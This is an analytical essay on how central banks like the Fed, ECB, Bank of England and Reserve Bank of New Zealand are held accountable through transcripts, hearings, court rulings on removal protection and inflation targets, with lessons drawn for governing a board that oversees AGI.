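FOMC members rarely vote against the chair, which makes their published votes less useful for judging individual officials. Calomiris (2020) counts 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013, 72 by Reserve Bank presidents and only four by governors. Governors had dissented 204 times between 1957 and 1993. Calomiris thinks members now settle their differences before the meeting to avoid embarrassment.

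The transcripts show much more disagreement than the votes. Meade (2005) found that under Alan Greenspan, the Fed chair from 1987 to 2006, the official dissent rate was 7.5 per cent, but members voiced disagreement about the short-term interest rate roughly 30 per cent of the time. A lack of dissent is therefore hard to interpret. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, takes it as evidence that views at the Fed have become less diverse, but members may instead be keeping their objections out of the vote.

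*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) records the policy each participant wanted at 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. The committee's decision moved almost one for one with the chair's preference and much less with anyone else's. After members dissented, their preferences had even less effect on later decisions. Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment by other members, although members might also dissent when they have already drifted away from the majority.

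The voting record also omits the views of the seven Reserve Bank presidents who have no vote in a given year. In December 2025 several of them signalled that they opposed a rate cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Silent Dissents' Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell's Cuts* (2025).

### The secret transcripts

From the mid-1970s, Fed staff taped FOMC meetings to help write the minutes. The staff later erased the tapes, as members believed, but first typed them up and kept the transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Although Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

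The discovery created a natural experiment, because members had spoken freely before it and knew afterwards that the public would eventually read their words. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared meetings from before and after the discovery and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Members who care about their reputations may prepare more thoroughly if outsiders will read what they say, which economists call discipline. They may also avoid standing out in case they are wrong, which is conformity. Discipline should show up more in the first part of the meeting, when members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. Conformity should show up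 more in the discussion of interest rates that follows, when they have to react to the chair's proposal on the spot.

Hansen and colleagues used a computer model to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, and compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. After the discovery, members read out prepared statements more in the policy discussion and talked to each other less. They spoke about 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but asked 29 per cent fewer questions.

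Something else might have changed in 1993, such as the state of the economy, so the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders already have a good idea of how able a veteran is, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a published transcript. They estimated this equation:

y = αᵢ + δₜ + ηE + φ(D × E) + ε

- y is some feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as how many numbers it contained.
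- αᵢ captures the member's usual habits, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting.
- E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve System.
- D is 1 after the discovery and 0 before it.
- η is the ordinary effect of another year of experience, φ is how much that effect changed after the discovery, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

For the count of numbers cited in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. The gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years of experience therefore shifted by 20 × 0.21, or about four numbers per meeting, after the discovery. The average before the discovery was about eight. The table shows the same comparison for other measures, as a percentage of their pre-discovery averages.

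| Change for newcomers relative to veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions | no clear change | −52% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics (one of three measures) | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with the chair | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and new topics to the economic discussion, which fits discipline. In the policy discussion, they said less and stayed closer to what everyone else said, which fits conformity. The pattern almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test as if the discovery had happened in 1990, so it probably wasn't just an older trend continuing. The evidence on dissent is weaker, because newcomers did not differ significantly from veterans on Meade and Stasavage's own measure of disagreement.

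To compare discipline with conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that discipline was probably at least as strong as conformity. That is plausible, but the measure could be misleading, because a newcomer who copies the committee's usual topics will also tend to match what the others say next time.

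*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines whether transparency improved committee members' advice. It uses a statistical model of their recommendations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often those recommendations suited the economy. Transparency improved the advice overall, largely because members hid their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. But the improvement came in recessions, and members gave better advice under secrecy during booms. Someone who worried mainly about inflation might therefore prefer a secret committee.

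These studies show that publicity can change officials' behaviour even when nobody can punish them. A board overseeing an AGI project would probably also prepare better and argue less freely if it knew that outsiders would read its transcripts. Fewer questions could be a serious problem on a board whose members were supposed to notice dangers that their colleagues had missed. A five-year delay in publishing transcripts might also be too long, because the transcript of a decision to release a dominant system could appear when it was too late to correct the decision.

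### Hearings and trust

There is less evidence that hearings change central banks' decisions. *Central banks in parliaments* (Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet, 2020) analysed the text of hearings with the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England from 1999 to 2019. The discussion mostly followed each bank's legal objectives, and its tone was more negative when inflation was further from the bank's aim. Legislators were therefore focused on the right things, but the study did not test whether their questions influenced later decisions.

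Levin and Skinner (2024) argue in *Central Bank Undersight* that Congress has a constitutional duty to supervise the Fed effectively, because regulating the value of money is one of Congress's powers. According to *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?* in The Regulatory Review, Robert Hetzel, who studied Burns's papers, considers the relationship between Congress and the Fed opaque. He wants the Fed to follow a published framework that Congress could check its decisions against.

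Public trust seems to depend more on results than on procedure. In Gallup polls, 58 per cent of Americans had confidence in Fed chair Jerome Powell in 2020, but only 36 per cent in 2023, after inflation surged. The Fed held press conferences and testified to Congress throughout. Such polls also reflect general feelings about politics and the economy, so they are a poor test of whether the public accepts the Fed's right to decide.

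### Tucker's tests for handing over power

An institution is legitimate if the people subject to its power have good reason to accept it, even when they dislike its decisions. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, proposed tests for this in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. A legislature should give a task to an insulated body only after wide public debate, and only if:

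- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost;
- politicians would have trouble keeping a commitment to the policy;
- the policy's instruments are likely to work, and experts outside the body can judge them;
- the body will not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
- the legislature is able to oversee both the body and the policy itself;
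- society can offer officials enough prestige to make them want to achieve the goal.

Expertise is not on the list because, as Tucker points out in his essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. The justification for insulation is the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described. But that problem occurs throughout government, so without the rule about distribution, Tucker's argument would justify delegating almost everything.

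In a presentation also called *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) distinguishes powers that could pass the tests after reform from those that never could. Lawmakers can fix a vague objective by rewriting it, but no redesign would make it right for an unelected board to set taxes.

*Unelected Power* also recommends that the body have a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, with more than one elected politician involved in appointing them. If politicians can overrule the body, the law should say so, and they should have to do it openly. In an emergency, the body should consult elected leaders before using its powers in ways that legislators never imagined.

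The Money and Banking blog, written by two economists, applied the tests to the Fed, with mixed results. The law does not rank the Fed's goals, and large asset purchases are less well understood than interest rates and may have greater effects on distribution. The blog still supports the Fed's independence, but calls for clear principles for when the Fed may use such tools.

### Do central banks pass?

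In *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, Morris (2025) argues that central banks fail Tucker's test on distribution even when they only set interest rates. Raising rates to reduce inflation puts some people out of work and holds down wages, which moves wealth from workers to owners of capital. Morris thinks independent central banks protect people who are already powerful, whereas constitutions often protect vulnerable minorities from the majority.

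Inflation redistributes too, so a bank that leaves rates alone is also choosing winners and losers. As a reply to Morris, this is weak because it supports the view that the decision can't be neutral. A better reply is that elected governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, if they are willing to. Morris wants a government job guarantee for this reason, and a compulsory savings scheme as another way to control inflation.

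Other critics object to how much the law leaves open. De Boer and van 't Klooster (2020) argued in *The ECB, the Courts and the Issue of Democratic Legitimacy after Weiss* that the ECB's mandate was written before anyone expected it to buy government bonds on a huge scale, so it has had to make choices that no elected body authorised. Climate policy raises the same difficulty. The Regulatory Review summarises two recent law review notes that disagree sharply about the Fed's powers. One argues that the Fed may fight inflation only when credit causes it, while the other argues that the law lets the Fed favour greener assets as collateral. If lawyers can read the same statute so differently, the public can't easily learn from it what Congress asked the Fed to do. Kohn advises staying away from contested aims that are not central to the mandate.

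In *Our Money*, the political theorist Leah Downey argues that legislatures should regularly revisit monetary policy, because a legislature that hands over a power indefinitely loses the ability to use it well. This would be a particular risk with AGI, because few legislators understand the technology now, and they would have even less reason to learn about it once a board was making the decisions.

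In *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, defends central bank independence. He argues that stable money is a public good that everyone relies on, and that protecting it affects groups unevenly but does not aim to favour any of them. He notes that some critics think central banks are too close to finance, while financial firms complain of too much regulation, but he accepts that these opposite complaints don't prove central banks right. His main argument is that Parliament gave the Bank its objectives and powers and can change them. This is a good argument in Britain but a weaker one for the ECB, because no parliament can change the ECB's mandate alone.

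In an April 2026 speech, *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, Bailey said that independence is less robust for financial stability than for monetary policy, because the objective is harder to measure and the decisions affect particular firms, which lobby against them. He said it was an open question how far an independent central bank should go on financial stability.

Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, proposes more practical limits in *Central Bank Independence* (2026), where she writes that independence is "not a technocratic blank cheque". She argues that before using extraordinary tools, a central bank should state which part of its mandate they serve, assess their costs, including effects on distribution, and plan how to stop using them. Outsiders should review the results afterwards. These steps would answer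 some of the complaints about asset purchases, but the central bank would still make the choices.

Australia gives its elected government the final decision on monetary policy. If the treasurer and the Reserve Bank can't agree, the cabinet can impose its own policy, but it has to accept responsibility and put its reasons and the bank's objections before Parliament. No government has used this power since the law passed in 1959, although Morris recounts that Paul Keating once threatened to use it to force a rate rise. A recent Labor government tried to abolish the power and failed.

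An AGI board's charter could include a similar override. The Australian version relies on publicity and the next election to deter abuse. That might not be enough if using the override would give the government control of a dominant AI system. Requiring the legislature to approve an override before it took effect would be safer than letting the government explain itself afterwards.

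## How courts have tested removal protection and the limits of the mandate

For more than a century, no president tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, so the protection the Federal Reserve Act gave governors went untested. Donald Trump tried in August 2025, and the resulting lawsuit led the Supreme Court to examine the for-cause removal rule in detail. European courts had already ruled on the suspension of a central bank governor and on whether the ECB had exceeded its mandate.

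### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook, an economist, joined the Board in 2022 under Joe Biden, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the federal agency that regulates housing finance, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she must resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter dismissing her, in which he wrote that she might have made false statements and that he had lost confidence in her integrity. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her.

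Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and filling Cook's seat could have given him a majority on the Board. She sued, and on 9 September a district court ordered the Fed to let her keep working. The judge held that "cause" covers only conduct in office, and that the Constitution entitled her to a hearing before dismissal. An appeals court left the order in place. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and on 29 June 2026 the Court refused by five votes to four.

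### What counts as cause

The government's broadest argument was that only the president, not the courts, can judge whether there is cause. But it conceded that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that a court can't tell whether a president has given a cause without first deciding what "cause" means.

The government argued that cause for removal meant any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a mere disagreement over policy. Cook argued that it meant only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility for the post, so private conduct before she took office could never count. The majority rejected both definitions and set what it called a substantial threshold. It said judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to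 the governor's duties, and whether it shows that the person is unfit for office or the president just wants someone more agreeable. Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep were enough for removal, governors would keep that in mind when deciding how to vote.

The majority also held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond before dismissal. Although the Act does not mention a hearing, the Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that officials with fixed terms were entitled to one, and the majority presumed Congress knew this when it wrote the Act in 1913. The process can be short and entirely in writing. It must include an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and Trump's social media post included none of these.

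Finally, the majority held that a court can keep a governor in office while the case continues. The government had argued that even a governor dismissed for an absurd reason should have to leave and perhaps collect back pay later. In practice, this part of the ruling has helped Cook most, because she has kept her vote on interest rates during the case. By contrast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court let Trump keep members of the Federal Trade Commission and two labour and employment boards out of office while they sued.

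### A tradition going back to 1791

The government did not dispute that Congress may protect Fed governors from dismissal, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in a dissent, arguing that the Constitution lets the president dismiss any executive official at will. The majority answered that the Fed continues a tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791. Private shareholders chose that bank's directors, and the president appointed and could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, warned that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in a bank under public control. Public expectations play a similar role in Barro and Gordon's model, which came nearly two centuries later.

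Thomas replied that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis. He added that the Fed's designers modeled it on European central banks, above all Germany's Reichsbank. Another weakness in the comparison is that most of the early directors were independent because private investors chose them, whereas the president appoints the Fed's governors. The history therefore better supports Congress's power to create a bank outside the government's control than its power to protect the president's own appointees from dismissal. The majority answered that the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy matters more than the details.

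That principle also limits the powers Congress can give the Fed. In footnote 6, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give it further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". If the Fed were asked to supervise AI developers, for example, Congress could not assume that the governors' removal protection would cover the new task.

### The opposite ruling on the same day

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

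The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous decision from 1935. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his back pay and won. The Court held that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power, so the president did not need to control it. Congress relied on that decision for 90 years when it created independent agencies.

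Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, noted that the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for large penalties. He regarded all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of agencies at will. An American board with power over private AI companies would look more like the FTC than the Fed.

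Roberts also made a democratic argument against insulated boards. He wrote that an agency freed from the president's control is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more dependent on Congress. Voters also find it harder to know whom to blame when the agency fails. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the voters' own representatives had created these agencies, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. Her reply is a persuasive defence of Congress's right to create such agencies, but it doesn't make it easier for voters to know whom to blame.

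Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Sonia Sotomayor took opposite sides in both cases, but both thought the rulings clashed. Barrett, who voted with the majority against the FTC and dissented in Cook's case, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether all of the Fed's regulatory powers were really connected to monetary policy. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify for the exception and how closely an agency had to resemble the early banks. She noted that the Fed can obtain civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like what the FTC does.

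| Justices | Protection for FTC members | Protection for Fed governors |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh | Unconstitutional | Constitutional |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Constitutional | Constitutional |
| Alito, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unconstitutional | Would have left the question open |
| Thomas | Unconstitutional | Unconstitutional |

Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh thought that the Constitution treats the two agencies differently. Kavanaugh relied on the Fed's history, but he also warned that uncertainty about its status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That risk is a good reason to want the exception, but it does little to explain the exception's limits. Five justices currently support the Fed's protection. If one left the Court, a new majority could narrow the ruling, although it would have to explain why it was departing from a recent precedent.

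### Trump's second attempt

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud, or whether mortgage fraud would be sufficient cause. The majority said Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure. Barrett objected that the district court's order barred Trump from removing Cook on the grounds stated in his letter, however fair the process. The majority read the order more narrowly, as blocking only the dismissal made in that letter.

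On 9 October 2026 the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. The opinion mentions that President Taft used a panel of the same name for the same purpose. Trump wrote in a memo that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said she would be at meetings in Europe that day (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). On 6 November the two sides jointly asked the judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*, 2026).

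The White House then moved the hearing to 14 December, five days after the Fed's December meeting. In a letter of 16 November, Lowell said Cook would not attend under the current terms. According to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), she would reconsider if the White House changed the committee's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. Lowell objected in particular to Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, who he said had prejudged the case. He also argued that taking part in an unfair process could damage the Fed's independence.

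Staying away from the hearing is risky for Cook. The Supreme Court required an opportunity to respond, and the government can argue that she had one and turned it down. The majority did not list an impartial panel among the things a governor must receive, so her lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a hearing before people who have already made up their minds does not count as an opportunity to respond.

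If Trump dismisses Cook again, the courts will have to apply the new threshold. The government can argue that someone who helps supervise banks must be honest with her own bank. Cook can reply that the alleged conduct was private and came before her appointment, and that no prosecutor has charged her. Judges may also consider the president's motives. Roberts wrote that their review should be deferential but not naive, and Trump's demands for lower rates make it easier to suspect that he wants a more agreeable governor.

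### The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, was criminally investigated rather than dismissed. The Justice Department examined whether he had lied to Congress in the summer of 2025 about renovating the Fed's headquarters. When Powell disclosed the inquiry in January 2026, he called it a pretext for pressure over interest rates. In March a federal judge blocked the department's subpoenas, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *Federal Judge Blocks Subpoenas Of Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026), and the department later dropped the case.

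On 30 September the Fed's inspector general reported that oversight of the renovation had been lax, but found no grounds for a criminal referral and no evidence that administrative misconduct caused the cost overruns. Two days later the Justice Department said it would not reopen the criminal investigation. Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026) adds that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, did not rule out action if evidence of wrongdoing emerged.

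For-cause removal rules do not protect officials from criminal investigation, and they shouldn't, since a governor who takes bribes ought to go to prison. But a government can also use investigations to put pressure on officials. Without even bringing a charge, prosecutors can take up an official's time and money and warn colleagues that the same could happen to them. The judge stopped the subpoenas only after Powell had spent two months under public suspicion. Political resistance also mattered. In January Thom Tillis, a Republican senator on the committee that handles Fed nominations, said he would oppose every nominee until the matter was resolved.

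### A suspended governor in Latvia

Europe's main case on the dismissal of a central bank governor also began with a criminal investigation. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him two days later but barred him from working as governor, which kept him away from the ECB's Governing Council. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both challenged the ban at the EU's Court of Justice.

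Latvia argued that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs, and that the ECB's Statute lets a governor go to the Court only over a dismissal. The Court rejected this distinction in February 2019, reasoning that a government could use a temporary ban to pressure a governor, and could keep renewing it until it had the same effect as dismissal.

The Court then looked for evidence of serious misconduct. It stressed that whether Rimšēvičs was guilty was a matter for the Latvian courts, and it wanted only sufficient indications that the accusation had a basis. None of the documents Latvia supplied contained any, so the Court annulled the ban. Normally it can only declare that a national authority's decision breaks EU law, not annul it.

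Rimšēvičs returned to work and served until his term ended that December. In 2021 the Court ruled in a related case that a governor's immunity for official acts does not cover corruption, and in December 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. If that verdict was right, the 2019 judgment returned a corrupt official to office. The judgment could still be sound, because a government that can suspend a governor without showing any evidence can do the same to an honest one. But strong protection can also keep a corrupt official in office. An AGI project could reduce that risk by letting a judge examine secret or incomplete evidence quickly and suspend a board member for a short, fixed period.

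### Germany's challenge to ECB bond purchases

In March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks began buying government bonds on a large scale to push inflation up towards 2 per cent. A group of Germans complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that this was really economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice for its opinion, and in December 2018 it upheld the programme, finding no obvious error in the ECB's reasoning.

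On 5 May 2020 the German court rejected that answer. By seven votes to one, it held that the European judges had reviewed the programme so lightly that their ruling was not binding in Germany. It also held that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing to show that it had weighed the programme's benefits for monetary policy against its side effects, including those on savers, house prices, government borrowing and companies that might otherwise have failed. But it did not find that the ECB had illegally financed governments.

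Their reasoning was partly democratic. Voters have little control over the ECB because it is independent, so judges should take particular care that it stays within the powers the member states gave it. This serious argument applies to any insulated board. But it is difficult to decide who should do the checking, because if each euro country's highest court could decide what the ECB may do, the bank might face a different mandate in every country. The EU's Court of Justice responded three days later that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law.

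The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB's Governing Council showed that they were proportionate. In June the Council discussed the benefits and drawbacks of the purchases, and the ECB released documents that the Bundesbank passed to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

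The ruling therefore made the ECB explain its policy better but did not change the policy. Politicians obtained a fuller account of the side effects than they had before, without gaining any power over interest rates, though some critics saw this as a fuss over paperwork. A court could ask an AGI board for something similar, such as a written assessment of how releasing a system would affect employment or national security. Judges can check whether a board has considered such effects much more easily than whether its technical judgement is right.

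### What courts can and cannot protect

A judge needs a formal decision to review. Trump's letter and Latvia's ban gave Cook and Rimšēvičs something to challenge, but Burns could hardly have sued Nixon over a telephone call or a hostile newspaper story. Courts also can't stop Congress from amending the Federal Reserve Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could define "cause" more precisely or specify how hearings must work.

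An AGI board's charter could settle several questions that Cook's case has left open. It could list the grounds for dismissal, state whether conduct before appointment counts, and treat a suspension as a dismissal. It could also require a court to decide before a member leaves, as the EU does for the ECB's Executive Board. In the United States, where the *Slaughter* ruling may prevent Congress from protecting members from dismissal, other rules could still make the board harder to capture. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority for decisions, though either rule could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

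Courts are better at protecting board members than at keeping a board within its mandate. A court order can keep a governor in office while judges decide the case, and Cook's has already lasted 15 months. The German court ruled five years after the bond purchases began, when they already exceeded €2 trillion. If an AGI board were about to release a dangerous system, a judge would have to stop it within days, based on a mandate that might be little more than "keep the system safe".

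Court rulings also work only if governments obey them. Latvia let Rimšēvičs return to work, and the Trump administration has left Cook in office while the case continues. A government that wanted control of a dominant AI system would have much more to gain by ignoring a judge than one that wanted control of a central bank.

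## How an inflation target makes a board answerable

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a board has met a goal as vague as "stable prices". Since 1990 central banks have therefore adopted inflation targets, which are published figures for the yearly rise in consumer prices they aim for. A working target needs a price index, a number, a time limit, a statistician outside the central bank, frequent publication and a consequence for missing the target.

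### New Zealand's contract

New Zealand adopted the first inflation target after nearly two decades in which inflation had mostly run at 10 to 15 per cent a year. Governments had tightened policy several times but reversed course once output and jobs suffered (McDermott and Williams, *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, 2018).

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made price stability the bank's primary function. Before appointing a governor, the finance minister had to agree on targets with that person and publish them. At least every six months, the bank had to publish its plan for meeting the targets and an assessment of its recent policy. A board made up mainly of outside directors reviewed the governor's performance, and the minister could have the governor removed if that performance was "inadequate". When Don Brash, the first governor under the Act, said he was surprised that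 the agreement was with him and not with the bank, the responsible minister explained that the government couldn't fire the whole bank but could fire him.

The first agreement, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), set an inflation target of 0 to 2 per cent by December 1992. New Zealand's consumer price index included mortgage costs, so raising interest rates to reduce inflation would at first have increased the official figure. The agreement kept the official index but also required the bank to publish one without this flaw and make sure that reputable outsiders could check it.

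The agreement also listed events that would reopen the target, such as a natural disaster or a change in the sales tax. That tax had risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent in July 1989, which could raise the price of a taxed good by 2.3 per cent (1.125/1.10 − 1), more than the top of the target range. The bank could allow for the direct effect of such an event, but not for any wage rises that followed.

The government could order the bank to pursue a different goal for up to 12 months at a time, but it had to publish the order and lay it before parliament. In *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand* (Brash, 1996), the governor considered a minister who wanted looser monetary policy before an election. The minister would have to announce that price stability was no longer the goal, and investors would probably push interest rates up in response. Nixon could press Burns in private partly because the Fed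 had no published target that his demands would have contradicted.

### The first misses

Inflation stayed within the range from 1991 until June 1995, when it reached 2.2 per cent after allowing for the listed shocks. In January 1996 Brash admitted in *An address to the Canterbury Employers Chamber of Commerce* that the bank had tightened policy too little in 1994. Later that year he asked an audience of central bankers why he still had his job.

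The outside directors had twice reviewed his performance and decided in his favour. His agreement required him to run policy "with the intention" of meeting the target, so a miss was not automatically grounds for dismissal. He had also kept policy tight and been more pessimistic about inflation than most other forecasters. But the directors and the minister insisted that inflation return to the range fairly soon.

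A new coalition government then widened the range to 0 to 3 per cent. The bank had expected inflation to peak at 2.6 per cent, which would have been within the new range. The bank also calculated the allowances for shocks itself. McDermott and Williams acknowledge that this exposed it to the criticism that it could adjust the figures to meet its goal, although few people made that criticism. A target is therefore a weaker check if the board can define its own exceptions, or if politicians can loosen the number whenever the board is about to miss it.

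### Three other versions

Britain holds the Bank of England to its inflation target by requiring the governor to explain large misses in a public letter to the chancellor, the finance minister. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* describes the rule, which has been in force since 1997 and applies when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The letter must give the reasons for the miss, the bank's response and how long inflation will take to return to target. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor must write again.

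The ECB chose its own inflation target. In 1998 it defined price stability as inflation below 2 per cent, and in 2003 it said it would aim for "below, but close to, 2 per cent". That left it unclear whether 1.5 per cent was a miss. The ECB removed this ambiguity in July 2021, when it adopted its present target of 2 per cent. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, compiles the price index used to measure inflation.

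The Fed adopted its 2 per cent target in January 2012. After years of inflation slightly below that, the FOMC announced in August 2020 that it would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time" to make up for such periods. It did not define "moderately" or "some time". Suppose inflation had been 1.5 per cent for five years, a total shortfall of 2.5 points. To bring the average back to 2 per cent, the Fed would need inflation of 2.5 per cent for five years or 4.5 per cent for one year. The public could not tell which of these would count as a miss. The FOMC dropped the averaging in August 2025, and Congress voted on none of these changes.

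### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

All four central banks then missed their targets by several points.

| | New Zealand | United Kingdom | Euro area | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Peak inflation | 7.3% (mid-2022) | 11.1% (October 2022) | 10.6% (October 2022) | about 7% (June 2022) |
| First interest rate rise | October 2021 | December 2021 | July 2022 | March 2022 |
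| Formal consequence of a miss | Board review, possible dismissal | Open letter | None | None |
| Head of the bank | Reappointed in 2022 | Stayed | Stayed | Reappointed in 2022 |

Bailey (2022) wrote his sixth letter in a row that December. He mainly blamed world energy and goods prices, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up further. Food prices had risen by 16.4 per cent in a year and accounted for 1.8 points of the 8.7-point miss. But he also pointed to a shortage of workers at home. Prices for consumer services, which depend more on domestic wages, were rising by 6.3 per cent a year.

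Chancellor Jeremy Hunt's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI Inflation* (2022), imposed no penalty and called the government's commitment to the bank's independence "absolute". Hunt was the third chancellor to answer one of the six letters. His predecessor, Kwasi Kwarteng, had lost his job in October after his tax cuts caused turmoil in the bond market.

New Zealand examined the decisions more thoroughly. An independent review by the economist Athanasios Orphanides and David Archer, a former assistant governor of the Reserve Bank, found that the bank had responded well to the pandemic at first but kept its stimulus going too long (Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026)). The reviewers concluded that policy took "a full year" to adjust once the stimulus had achieved its purpose, according to interest.co.nz's *The stimulus was too strong for too long* (2026). Their report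 came out in September 2026, four years after inflation peaked.

The review also criticised a 2018 law that had added an employment goal. *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response* (Farrar, 2026) reports the review's finding that the second goal gave the bank more discretion and drew attention away from prices. Parliament removed that goal in December 2023, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*. The employment goal may well have delayed the bank's response, but inflation peaked higher in Britain and the euro area, where the law put prices first. Both depended more on imported gas than New Zealand did, so the comparison doesn't show that the employment goal was harmless.

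None of the four heads lost office over the miss. Adrian Orr, New Zealand's governor, resigned in March 2025, but after a dispute about the bank's funding. The closest thing to a penalty came in Australia, where the government decided in 2023 not to extend Philip Lowe's term as governor. Lowe had suggested that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024. Ministers said they wanted fresh leadership.

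### Would harsher penalties help?

The target still had some effect. Inflation of 11 per cent was clearly far from the 2 per cent target, and central banks had to explain the difference repeatedly. Investors' and forecasters' long-term inflation expectations also stayed much closer to 2 per cent than in the 1970s, which probably made inflation easier to bring down.

A harsher penalty could easily backfire. US inflation was above 2 per cent from the spring of 2021 until at least the end of 2025. If missing the target had been legal cause for dismissal, a president could have removed any Fed governor who served in those years and appointed someone who wanted lower interest rates, which would have pushed inflation up further.

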